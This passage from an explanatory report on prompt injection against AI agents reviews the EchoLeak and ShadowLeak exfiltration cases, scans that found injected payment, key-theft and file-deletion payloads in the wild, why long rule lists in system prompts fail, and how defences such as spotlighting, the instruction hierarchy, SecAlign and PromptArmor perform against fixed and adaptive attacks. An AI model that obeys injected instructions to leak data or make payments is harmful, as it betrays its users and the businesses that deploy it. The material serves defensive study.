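Copilot had all three parts of the trifecta, although it had no tool for sending messages. It could send information out because its chat window displayed images. This worked much like a tool call, because the model wrote text in a fixed format and software outside the model acted on it. Someone who applied the Rule of Two to Copilot's obvious features would have found [A] and [B] and might have missed [C]. The shop's first assistant can also send information out if its chat window loads images from any address. In that case, private data and a stranger's text would complete the trifecta.

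According to Reddy and Gujral, Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and the details became public on 11 June under the reference CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database at 7.5, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records. Ravia reports Microsoft's confirmation that the flaw affected no customers. EchoLeak is therefore good evidence that such an attack could work against a widely used product, but not that anyone suffered from it. (Aim also sells protection against such attacks, and the claim that this was the first of its kind to need no click is its own.)

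Two related cases show other ways data can leave. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in the same product, discovered in February 2024. An emailed injection made Copilot search the inbox and hide what it found in a link, which the user still had to click. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also covers ShadowLeak, which affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. A crafted email led the agent to visit a web address that contained data from the inbox. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so it might leave no trace in the victim's browser or in their employer's monitoring of its own computers. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and again the case is not evidence of an attack on the public.

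### What people have found in the wild

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for prompt injections on the public web. Its researchers searched Common Crawl, an archive that collects two to three billion pages a month, for phrases typical of injections. They then used Google's Gemini model to classify the intent of each candidate and reviewed the results by hand. Most pages the phrase search found were harmless, because articles that explain prompt injection contain the same phrases.

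The genuine injections included pranks that told assistants to change their tone, requests to add context to summaries, attempts to make assistants promote a business, and attempts to keep AI agents away. Google classed a smaller group, aimed at stealing data or deleting files, as malicious, and this group grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no absolute numbers, so the increase could be from 100 cases to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. The search covered only known phrases and left out most social media.

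The malicious injections were low in quality. Google mostly found individual site owners who seemed to be experimenting or playing pranks, and it saw no significant use of the more advanced techniques that researchers had published in 2025. It considered the file-deletion example unlikely to succeed. It still expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents are becoming more valuable targets and attackers can use agents to automate their work.

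Forcepoint reported ten injections from live websites in the same week. *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, in Infosecurity Magazine, describes one that gave agents a payment link, a fixed amount of $5,000 and complete instructions for the transfer. Forcepoint's researcher concluded from this detail that the injection was meant for immediate use. Others contained instructions to hand over secret keys, delete files or recommend a consultant. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, but Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites and took this as a sign of organised tooling.

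Attempts to obtain money have continued. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Ordinary web crawls can miss servers that no other page links to, so an academic study, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), added 3,346 snapshots from Censys and Shodan, two services that index internet-connected machines. It selected only snapshots that matched at least one sign of an injection, so the figure counts candidates to check, not attacks.

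These searches measure attempts. A scan can find an instruction on a page, but it cannot show whether an agent read or followed it, or whether anyone lost money as a result. Evidence of harm must come from individual incidents, which are harder to find. One possible example is the compromise of production releases of Cline, a coding agent, which Willison (2026) covers in *Clinejection*. It began with a prompt to an issue triager, a system that sorts incoming reports about the software. Scans of public pages also miss private email, the entry point for both EchoLeak and ShadowLeak. Anyone who knows the shop's address can use the same route.

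## Why do rule lists in system prompts become unmanageable as tools are added?

Developers often try to control an assistant by adding rules to its system prompt. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, call this the typical approach and warn that adding an instruction gives little assurance that the model will follow it. Each new tool lengthens the list, which makes it harder to write without gaps and contradictions, and models follow less of a longer list. The rules are also only text in the context, so an attacker's text can compete with them.

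### How many rules the tools need

Two of the shop assistant's tools are there to bring in other people's text, and three take consequential actions. Text from either of the first two could influence any of these actions, so the developer has to decide about 2 × 3 = 6 flows.

| Source of the text | Issue refund | Change address | Send email |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviews | Never | Never | Only to tell the shop's staff about a complaint |
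| Customer email | If the sender bought the item and it arrived damaged | If the sender placed the order and the van has not left | Only in reply to the sender |

An agent with *r* tools that read untrusted content and *s* tools that act has *r* × *s* flows. The shop has nine if it also counts the delivery notes that come with order lookups. An agent with ten tools of each kind has 100, and each new source of untrusted content adds ten more.

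This product is the number of decisions, and one sentence can cover many of them. A single rule against acting on reviews would cover nearly all of that row. Customer email needs more rules, because the shop wants customers to be able to request refunds and address changes by email. Each type of request has its own conditions, and some conditions need exceptions, for instance when the sender received the chair as a gift.

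The count also leaves out the ordinary rules that every tool needs, such as a maximum refund, and the ways text can reach an action through an intermediate tool, such as the order lookup. The instructions people give to agents are already long. In *AGENTIF* (2025), a test based on real agent applications, they average 1,723 words and about 11.9 constraints.

### When sensible rules collide

Suppose one of the shop's rules is to answer every question about a delivery, and another is never to send order details to an email address that is not on the order. A woman emails from her own account to ask when the sofa her husband ordered will arrive. The assistant cannot follow both rules. The developer could add an exception for anyone who gives the order number and postcode, but the label on the packaging may show both, so a neighbour could get the details too.

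To rule out such collisions, the developer has to compare every pair of rules. A list of *n* rules contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 15 for six rules and 4,950 for 100. Most pairs will be harmless, but the developer does not know in advance which ones. Elder and colleagues tested models with up to ten instructions at a time and found that tension and conflict between instructions grew as the number of instructions increased. They consider this an important reason why models do worse with longer lists. They also built a tool that scores the conflict in a prompt, so that developers can see the effect of adding an instruction.

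If the developer misses a conflict, the model's training determines the outcome. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models 444 tasks that each contained two incompatible rules, such as a ban on the letter "e" and a requirement to use the word "telephone". The models resolved these conflicts in consistent ways that no prompt had specified. When a required word contained a banned letter, they used the word in 73% of cases and never followed the ban.

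Giving one instruction priority over another does not reliably resolve conflicts between them. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) cites a test by Geng and colleagues (2025) in which GPT-4o obeyed the primary instruction in 47.0% of conflicts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 20.3%. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

### The arithmetic of compliance

Now suppose that the rules do not conflict and nobody is attacking. If the model keeps each rule with probability *p*, and its failures are independent, it keeps all *n* rules with probability

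pⁿ.

If a model follows each rule 99% of the time, independently of the others, it follows every rule in a list of 10 about 90% of the time, in a list of 40 about 67% of the time, and in a list of 100 about 37% of the time. To follow all 100 rules 90% of the time, it could break each rule only about once in 950 cases.

For a single conversation, *n* should include only the rules that apply. Few of the shop's rules apply when a customer asks how wide a table is, and the assistant cannot break a refund rule if nobody mentions money. The experiments on long lists mostly use writing tasks in which every rule applies to every answer, so they are harder for the model than a typical conversation.

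### Experiments with growing lists

Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, asked 20 models from seven providers to write a business report containing between 10 and 500 required keywords. At 500, the best model included 68% of them. According to Kutomanov's summary in *Instruction Capacity* (2026), reasoning models such as o3, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, were almost flawless up to a certain number of keywords and then got worse quickly. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell linearly and GPT-4o's exponentially. When the list was long, most errors were omissions.

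These results may be out of date. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions in one year* describes a 2026 rerun of the same test. The improvement claimed in the title concerns the easiest kind of rule in these experiments, and Arize sells tools for monitoring AI applications.

*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) used a stricter measure, the share of answers that followed every rule. Five models each wrote short essays under 10 to 160 rules. Five of the rules were always the same: a word-count range, an exact number of paragraphs, a fixed first word, a fixed closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The rest required or banned particular words. Programs checked all the answers, 960 for each model.

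| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | 120 or 160 rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 0% |

Eliav also presented the rules as lists, plain text, prose and tables, and all led to the same collapse. Moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message helped two models, hurt two and made no clear difference to Claude Sonnet 5. The paper is a single-author preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, but Eliav has released the code and raw results.

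Vasileva's main experiment used shorter lists of harder rules. The 15 models wrote short texts under one to 12 rules drawn from 36 types, such as avoiding a letter or making each sentence longer than the last. On average, they kept a single rule about 71% of the time. GPT-5.5 did best, and its rate of keeping every rule fell below 50% at seven rules. Claude Opus 4.7 reached that point at six, and 12 of the 15 models reached it at three or fewer. Vasileva's headline claim that reliability breaks down beyond five or six rules therefore describes only the two strongest models. A limit on output length also lowered some scores. Claude Opus 4.7 moved from tenth place to second when its limit rose from 4,096 tokens to 16,384.

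*COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on conversations with four to ten user messages. It spread the rules over each conversation, as users often do, and scored only the last reply. On average, the models passed 33.4% of tasks with one format rule, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. A second part of the test used requirements about meaning, such as keeping a persona or staying within a topic, which more closely resemble the rules in an ordinary system prompt. The models met 90.6% of these individual requirements, but they met every requirement in only 75.7% of tasks with one to three requirements and 28.3% of tasks with 15 to 20. Other language models judged most of these requirements, and changing the judge moved a model's score by about seven percentage points.

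### Why the thresholds differ

| Test | Kind of rule | Measure | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jaroslawicz and colleagues | Include a keyword | Share of rules kept | 68% at 500 rules, best model |
| Kutomanov | Replace one word with another in a meaningless text | Share of correct replacements | 95% at 37 to 38 rules, GPT-4o mini |
| Eliav | Mostly include or avoid a word | Every rule kept | Below 2% at 80 rules, all five models |
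| Vasileva | 36 types, many of which need counting | Every rule kept | Below 50% at 7 rules, best model |
| Xu and colleagues | Exact control of format | Every rule kept | 12.5% at 3 rules, average of 14 models |

Much of the difference comes from how the studies measure success. A report with 68% of 500 keywords leaves out 160, so it would count as a complete failure in Eliav's test. The difficulty of the rules also matters a lot. In Vasileva's experiment, the models included a required word 98% of the time when that was the only rule, but wrote a sentence that correctly stated its own word count only 22% of the time. Xu and colleagues chose rules that were hard even one at a time, and kept only tasks that a strong model had solved at least once in eight attempts.

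In all of these results, the chance of keeping every rule falls as the list grows, and it falls much faster than the share of individual rules kept. The shop can't use these results to work out how many rules it can safely write.

### Where the simple formula fails

The formula pⁿ gives every rule the same probability, but models follow some rules more reliably than others. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on one rule at a time. The model always obeyed a ban on commas but met one character-count rule only 62% of the time. A better formula multiplies the separate probabilities, p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, so a few unreliable rules can largely determine the result. The three hardest rules in that test had success rates of 62%, 73% and 81%, which multiply to 37%.

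Adding rules can also lower *p*. Claude Sonnet 5 kept all of Eliav's first 10 rules 93.8% of the time, which implies a *p* of about 99.4%. At that rate it would have kept all of 40 rules 77% of the time, but it did so only 23.8% of the time, a *p* of about 96.5%. The extra rules were easier on average than the five fixed ones, so their difficulty does not explain the drop. Vasileva found a similar decline and fitted the average chance of keeping any one of *k* rules as 72.0% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹. Xu and colleagues saw no such decline, but they tested at most three format rules.

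Failures on different rules are not fully independent, though Vasileva found only a weak average correlation between them, 0.067 on a scale where 1 would mean that they always failed together. The strongest links were between rules that depended on the same feature of the text. For example, an essay with the wrong number of sentences broke every rule about sentences. In the shop, an assistant that mistakes a stranger for the buyer could break the refund, address and email rules at once.

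### Tests on real agent prompts

Agents receive rules from several places and must follow them over many steps. *The Compliance Gap* reports that even the best success rate on *AGENTIF*'s long instructions was below 30%. Kutomanov adds that models did worst when constraints had a complex structure or came from tool descriptions, both of which become more common as an agent gains tools.

In *OCTOBENCH*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 217 programming tasks inside three coding agents that people use at work. The rules came from the system prompt, the user's request, the project's policy files, tool descriptions and saved memory. Tasks averaged 32.7 yes-or-no checks each, and three language models judged the full record of what the agent did, including its tool calls. The researchers removed contradictions between the rules beforehand, so conflicts do not explain the models'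 failures.

Claude Opus 4.5 did best, passing 85.6% of the checks, but it passed every check in only 28.1% of tasks. The other seven models passed 80% to 84% of the checks, and passed every check in 10% to 18% of tasks. The surrounding software also made a large difference, with Claude Opus 4.5 completing 20.0% of tasks without a violation in one coding agent and 40.2% in another.

With *p* at 85.6% and *n* at 32.7, the simple formula predicts that only about 0.6% of tasks would be free of violations. The actual share was over forty times higher, so the failures must have been concentrated in some of the tasks. Even so, the best model broke at least one rule in more than seven tasks out of ten.

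Longer sessions may add to the problem. Xu and colleagues found no effect of length between four and ten user messages. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) extended conversations to 50 messages and found that even with one constraint, accuracy fell by an average of 26% between the first reply and the last. It fell by 38% with three constraints from the start, and by 63% when the user added the second and third along the way, though part of the 63% drop reflects having three rules at the end instead of one. An agent working through the shop's inbox could easily take 50 steps, but tool results are not chat messages, so its compliance might fall faster or more slowly.

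### Rules about wording and rules about refunds

Most of these experiments test rules about wording and format. A program can check such rules reliably, but following them does not require the model to judge who wrote a request or whether the sender owns the order. *The Compliance Gap* points out that output checks also miss rules about process, such as an instruction to read each file individually, because the finished text may look the same either way. Ding and colleagues partly avoid this problem by examining tool calls, but their checks mostly concern good programming practice, not attacks.

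The format tests may overstate how often models break simple bans. The models Vasileva tested avoided a forbidden word 98% of the time when that was the only rule and about 90% of the time across all list lengths. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, found that models still followed bans well when they had other work to do, while compliance fell most for rules about how to end a reply. The assistant might therefore follow a ban on refunding an order because of a review more reliably than a rule to end every refund conversation with the complaints address.

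Most of the shop's rules for customer email require more judgement than a simple ban. To decide whether a sender may change an address, the assistant has to identify her, find the order and check that the van has not left. It can get any of these wrong even when it is trying to follow the rule. Experiments on word counts provide little evidence of how often that would happen, so they are better evidence that long lists are a problem than of how long a list has to be before it becomes one.

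### More reasoning, retries and reminders

Letting models reason improves compliance. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, Qwen3.5 27B passed 22.3% of tasks with reasoning off and 37.6% with it on. GPT-OSS 120B rose from 12.7% at its lowest reasoning setting to 23.1% at its highest. But reasoning also lengthened the Qwen models' replies from about 700 tokens to more than 5,000.

Vasileva, in contrast, found no benefit from asking three models to plan before they wrote. She gave the models the same output limit with and without a plan, and raising the limit alone helped one of them. The two results are compatible if models benefit from a higher output limit and not from an instruction to plan. She also let models correct their own answers or make five attempts, which raised the number of rules they could handle by one or two at most. The shop could use these methods only before a tool runs,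 since a second attempt cannot reverse a refund made by the first.

Repeating a rule takes less work. Mittal tested three models on single formatting rules combined with other tasks, such as arithmetic problems. With no added task, the models followed the rule 86% to 89% of the time. With five arithmetic problems added, they followed it 67% to 72% of the time. Mittal then put the rule under a prominent label and ended the prompt with a reminder to follow all formatting instructions, and compliance rose to between 93% and 100%. The comparison overstates the reminder's effect, because the new prompts also left out a writing task that the original ones contained.

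Mittal's reminder was unreliable with several rules. Its effect ranged from a gain of 25 percentage points to a loss of 20, though each of these results comes from few prompts. Kutomanov describes an earlier test, MMMT-IF, in which up to six requirements accumulated over a conversation about images. Repeating all of them at the end of the input raised the share that models met by 22.3 points. That reminder may have worked better with several rules because it restated the requirements, whereas Mittal's only referred back to them.

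### Loading rules only when a tool is used

A developer can also keep most of the rules out of the context until they are needed. When the model writes a refund call, the software can hold the call, add the refund rules and run the model again to confirm or withdraw it. An agent with 100 flows might then have only ten rules in its context, one for each source that could influence the refund. At p = 0.99, the simple formula gives a 90% chance of keeping all ten, compared with 37% for the full list.

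The method also reduces the number of pairs of rules to check for collisions, from 4,950 in a single list of 100 rules to 450 in ten separate groups of ten. This works only if rules from different groups don't apply in the same conversation. When a customer asks for a refund for one chair, a new address for another and an email confirming both, rules from three groups apply.

The evidence for loading rules on demand is indirect. *AGENTIF* suggests splitting tasks into smaller ones with shorter instructions. In the experiment by Canaverde and colleagues, accuracy returned to its starting level whenever a new constraint replaced an old one, although it then fell more quickly than before. This suggests that software should remove the refund rules once the refund is complete, not just add the next group. Less encouragingly, Ding and colleagues found that coding agents consistently had more trouble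 with rules in skill files, which hold instructions for a particular kind of job, than with rules in saved memory.

Rules that are loaded only when needed can also arrive too late. For example, the refund rules may tell the assistant to ask for a photograph, but it may have already promised the customer her money before it reads them. The choice of rules must also be protected from injected text. Software can select them by the name of the tool, which a reviewer cannot change, but if the model chooses which file to open, injected text can influence the choice.

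### Why a rule in the prompt cannot enforce itself

Suppose the shop has solved all these problems, and in 99.9% of ordinary conversations its assistant follows the rule against issuing refunds based on instructions in reviews. That figure is a poor guide to the assistant's safety, because an attacker can keep rewriting his review until the assistant breaks the rule.

The rule does not automatically override the review, since both are text in the same context. Someone could write a review saying that the ban does not cover emergencies, or that head office changed the policy this morning. The model has to weigh that claim against the rule, and may have only the rest of the context as evidence.

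Exceptions make attacks easier. If the prompt allows immediate refunds for recalled products, the man with the £140 bookcase no longer has to argue against the ban and only has to convince the assistant that his bookcase was recalled. A longer list can contain more such exceptions, and each one the developer adds for honest customers may also give an attacker a new false claim to make.

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites evidence that models give more weight to claims of authority or expertise than to the formal ranking of instructions. Such models would be more likely to follow a review that claims to come from head office. Vasileva raises the possibility that an attacker could add so many demands to a prompt that the model drops its safety rules, but she did not test this.

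A rule in the prompt can still help. A well-chosen prompt greatly improved GPT-4's score in the separation test by Zverev and colleagues, though nobody in that test was adapting the data to defeat the prompt. The shop has good reason to keep its rule against issuing refunds that reviews ask for, as long as it does not rely on the rule to control payments. A refund limit in the payment software would hold even if a review completely misled the model.

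## How well do defences meant for every application work?

A generic defence is one meant to work unchanged in any application, such as extra training for the model or a program that scans text for injections. These defences now stop most known attacks, and some models released in 2026 resist attacks far better than the versions they replaced. But an attacker who can study a defence and keep trying still often succeeds.

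The defences act at different points between a stranger's text and the model's output. Software can mark the text before the model reads it. The model's developer can train it to give such text less authority. A separate program can inspect the text and block it or remove part of it.

### Marking untrusted text and repeating the request

Marking, which Microsoft's researchers call spotlighting, changes how untrusted text looks to the model. When the shop's review tool returns its results, the software puts special markers around them or alters the text throughout, for example by placing an unusual character between the words. The developer explains the mark in the system prompt and tells the model not to follow instructions in marked text. Marking requires no training, so it can be added to any model. David C lists it among techniques that make injection harder, and notes that even simple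 tags around outside content can help.

The mark is only a hint, because the model still has to connect it with a rule elsewhere in the context and follow that rule. An attacker who can guess the marks may also try to imitate them, so some designs vary them to stop outsiders from predicting them, as the literature review by Wang and colleagues describes.

An even simpler defence is for the software to repeat the customer's question after the reviews, so that it comes last in the context. This makes the genuine request more prominent but leaves the injected one in place, so an agent can both summarise the reviews and issue the refund.

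*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) measured simple versions of both methods on AgentDojo, a widely used test in which an agent works with simulated banking, travel, office and Slack tools. The test pairs 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 cases. The researchers tried four standard attack texts on an agent running GPT-4.1 and counted a case as a successful attack if any of the four worked. With no defence, the attack success rate was 54.5%. Putting markers around the tool results lowered it only to 51.5%, while repeating the user's request lowered it to 29.9%. Repetition also raised the share of user tasks that the agent completed under attack from 64.3% to 76.4%, so it is worth having even though it stops fewer than half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed.

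### Training a model to rank instructions by source

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the instruction hierarchy, a method that trains a model to rank instructions by their source. The system prompt outranks the user's message, which outranks anything a tool returns. The training examples include conflicts between these levels, and the model learns to follow the higher-ranking instruction. Because the ranking is trained into the model's weights, developers who use the model get it without doing anything.

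If a customer tells the shop's assistant that the limit on discounts no longer applies, a model with this training should still follow the limit in the system prompt. If a review contains an instruction to refund an order, the model should give that instruction the lowest priority.

The ranking works only if the model recognises the source correctly. Ye and colleagues found that a model can internally register text that sounds like a user as user text, even when it arrives in a tool result. A customer who pastes a review into the chat causes a different problem, because the reviewer's words then have the rank of her message. An injected instruction may also not conflict with any higher-ranked instruction, as when a review claims that a product has been recalled and the shop's prompt permits refunds for recalled products.

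Later work has tried to strengthen the distinction between sources. ASIDE's rotated embeddings (2025) and the gravity-weighted training of a Llama 3.1 model (2026) both made models follow fewer instructions in data, but neither comes close to guaranteeing that a model will ignore them.

OpenAI's results for its GPT-5.6 models suggest that the ranking holds better against users than against tool results. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, the company defines a direct injection as a user's attempt to override higher-priority instructions. In figures updated in August 2026, about 0.05% of direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded. OpenAI produced these attacks with GPT-Red, a model it trained to find weaknesses in other models. In its tests of indirect injection, 3.77% of attacks on Sol succeeded. The gap is only suggestive because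 the two tests used different material, but the indirect rate is the more relevant one for an agent that reads strangers' email.

### Training on pairs of good and bad replies

A model can also learn from inputs that contain injections. StruQ (2024) puts the genuine request and the outside data into separate parts of the input, then trains models on a mixture of clean inputs and inputs with an instruction planted in the data. The target is always the reply to the genuine request. This raises the probability of that reply, but the training includes no examples of the wrong reply, which follows the planted instruction.

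SecAlign trains on examples that each contain an input *x* with an injection in it, a good reply y⁺ that answers the genuine request, and an added bad reply y⁻ that follows the injection. For the shop, *x* might contain a request to summarise a bookcase's reviews, the reviews themselves, and the planted instruction. The good reply would be a summary, and the bad one would be a call to the refund tool.

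The training method is direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the model's weights to make this quantity small on average:

L = −log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to reply *y* after input *x*, and π₀(y|x) is the probability from a frozen copy made before this training began. Each fraction measures how much more or less likely a reply has become. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a positive number that the researchers choose. The larger β is, the less the model has to depart from the frozen copy to make the loss small.

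At the start of training, both fractions are 1, so their logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log ½, or about 0.69. Suppose that β is 1 and that training doubles the probability of the summary and halves that of the refund call. The bracket is then log 2 + log 2 = log 4, σ(log 4) is 0.8, and the loss falls to about 0.22. The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms, so training can also reduce it while making the good reply less likely, as long as the probability of the bad reply falls by a larger factor.

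SecAlign can make a model less useful. Shi and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it did poorly on AgentDojo's ordinary tasks even without an attack, which they attribute to a weaker ability to follow instructions. Meta SecAlign, a later version, gives untrusted input a separate role in the model's format.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026; not the Wang and Li who wrote the literature review) tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign in *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*. It lowered the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks on Llama 3.1 from 7.59% to 0.95%, but it also lowered the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 27.8% to 23.7%. The researchers then trained an attacking model against it on InjecAgent, a test of mostly single-step injections, and the attack success rate exceeded 60%. The attacker's training does not account for the whole difference,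 because the test also changed, but the success rate on InjecAgent did rise during that training.

Their own method has the model learn from its mistakes. They planted instructions in about half of the tool results in recorded tasks and had the model propose three actions at each step. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, explained why the correct action was better than those proposals. The researchers then trained the smaller model to produce the explanation followed by the correct action. The adaptive attack's success rate against it stayed below 20%. For a second model, Qwen3 8B, removing the comparison with its own proposals from the training raised the attack's final success rate from 17.0% to 65.0%.

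These results are promising, but they come from the method's inventors, who tested it against one kind of adaptive attacker. Without an attack, the method raised task completion on Llama but lowered it from 60.8% to 51.6% on Qwen3 8B. Llama's low attack success rates on AgentDojo also call for some caution, because a model that completes only about a quarter of users' tasks probably also fails at many of the attacker's.

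### Separate detectors

A detector is a program that estimates whether a piece of text, such as a tool result, contains an injection. If the estimate passes a threshold, the software withholds the text or stops the task. The simplest detectors look for known phrases. David C warns against relying on these detectors because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways.

Other detectors are small language models trained on labelled examples of clean and injected text. They run quickly and use little compute, but they can make many errors. In the comparison by Shi and colleagues, a classifier from the security company Protect AI wrongly flagged 28.4% of clean tool results and missed 22.0% of injected ones. Raising the threshold for flagging text would reduce the false alarms but let more injections through.

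DataSentinel uses a model's vulnerability to injections to detect them. It asks a second model, trained to be more vulnerable, to repeat a secret word, and includes the suspect text with the request. If the text stops the model from producing the word, DataSentinel treats the text as contaminated. In the same comparison, DataSentinel almost never flagged a clean result, but it missed 48.8% of the injections.

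MELON checks the agent's actions by running it a second time with the user's request masked. If the agent makes the same tool call, the call probably came from the data rather than the user. The attack success rate fell to 3.2%, but the method requires running the agent twice.

Wang and colleagues' literature review also covers detectors that work inside the model, for example by measuring whether attention shifts from the system prompt to untrusted text. To use such a detector, a developer needs the model's internal numbers, which companies that sell access to large models generally do not provide.

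### A second model that finds and removes injections

PromptArmor, the defence that Shi and colleagues propose, uses an ordinary language model as the detector and then tries to save the rest of the text. It works as follows:

1. The software intercepts each tool result before the agent reads it.
2. It asks a second model, the guard, whether the result contains an injection. The guard can compare the text with the user's task and look for instructions that do not belong to it.
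3. If the guard finds one, it copies out the injected words.
4. The software searches the original text for those words in that order, allowing for differences in spaces and punctuation, and deletes the passage.
5. The agent continues with the remaining text.

So the shop's agent could still tell a customer what honest reviewers think of the bookcase. A detector that blocks the whole result would lose that information. This loss probably explains why DataSentinel reduced the share of completed tasks in the table below despite its very low false alarm rate.

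| Defence on AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 agent | Clean results flagged | Injected results missed | User tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 64.3% | 54.5% |
| Markers | – | – | 67.5% | 51.5% |
| Repeated request | – | – | 76.4% | 29.9% |
| Protect AI's classifier | 28.4% | 22.0% | 29.7% | 18.9% |
| DataSentinel | 0.1% | 48.8% | 46.4% | 38.6% |
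| MELON | – | – | 58.6% | 3.2% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-3.5 | 11.2% | 15.7% | 51.4% | 6.8% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 | 0.6% | 0.1% | 72.0% | 0.0% |

The guard has to be fairly capable. GPT-3.5 lacked a definition of prompt injection, and missed 60.2% of injected results until the researchers added one to its instructions. Among the open Qwen3 models, the smallest (0.6 billion parameters) wrongly flagged 62.6% of clean results, while the 32-billion-parameter version made almost no errors.

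PromptArmor's guard also reads the attacker's text, so in principle it is open to injection too. GPT-4.1 did well as a guard even though attacks on an undefended GPT-4.1 agent succeeded more than half the time. Detecting an injection seems easier than ignoring one while doing another task. But the standard attacks in AgentDojo open conspicuously, so they are close to the easiest case for a guard.

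### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

Every figure in the table comes from tests with standard attack texts, not ones adapted to the defence under test. In real use, an attacker can adapt the attack to the defence. Wang and colleagues found that 14 of the 37 attack papers they reviewed use automated search to improve the attack, but that researchers still mostly test defences against handwritten templates.

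In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to beat 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences.

Shi and colleagues tested PromptArmor against an adaptive attack, using an automated tool that generates attack texts and refines the ones that work. When the tool ran against agents protected by PromptArmor, its five best texts succeeded only 0.34% of the time. The same texts succeeded only 37.0% of the time against an undefended agent, compared with 70.5% for texts the tool had refined against that agent. The tool apparently had not found strong attacks that also got past PromptArmor. Someone with more time or a better search might find them, so the result shows that PromptArmor resists this tool but is weak evidence of how it would perform against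 the best possible attacker.

Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) caution in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* that different kinds of defence intervene at different layers and that their results are not directly comparable. A defence that lets through 1% of attacks based on old templates may be weaker than one that lets through 15% of attacks from an attacker trained to beat it.

### Results for current models

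In July 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities, tests and risks, for its model Claude Opus 5. Anthropic had replaced one outside test because its models were scoring at or near the maximum. The security company Gray Swan built the replacement with several model developers and government institutes in Britain and the United States. The new test has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which Gray Swan selected because they worked against several models.

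Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The rates were 0.5% and 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and 3.1% and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks were fixed in advance, and Anthropic itself ran the comparison between its models and those of its competitors.

Anthropic also tested models against attackers that adapt. In the coding test, a Gray Swan system that learns how to exploit models makes 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. The browser test uses attacks from professional testers, with ten attempts in each of 129 environments. The table gives results for models with reasoning switched on.

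| Model | Coding: successful attempts | Coding: scenarios broken | Browser: successful attempts | Browser: scenarios broken | Browser with all safeguards: scenarios broken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 7 of 40 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
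| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 8 of 40 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is large, but in the coding test part of it may be due to how the test was run. The attacking system had practised these scenarios on earlier models but not on Opus 5, so an attacker with time to practise on Opus 5 might do better. A good result in one setting also does not always carry over to another. Almost every attack on Mythos 5 failed in the coding test, but attacks on it in the browser test succeeded nearly 30% of the time.

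The last column adds two safeguards, one that checks tool results for instructions before the model acts on them and one that blocks tool calls that look dangerous. Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat both independently. But the chances of getting past each one can be multiplied only if the two fail for unrelated reasons. An email that sounds like routine business might get past the first and also make the resulting tool call look normal.

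The zero in that column, from 129 scenarios, is an excellent result, but it doesn't prove that the problem is solved. If 2% of all such scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would still contain no vulnerable ones about 7% of the time. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* presents the result as a possible solution, but also notes that OpenAI admitted last December that nobody may ever fully solve prompt injection.

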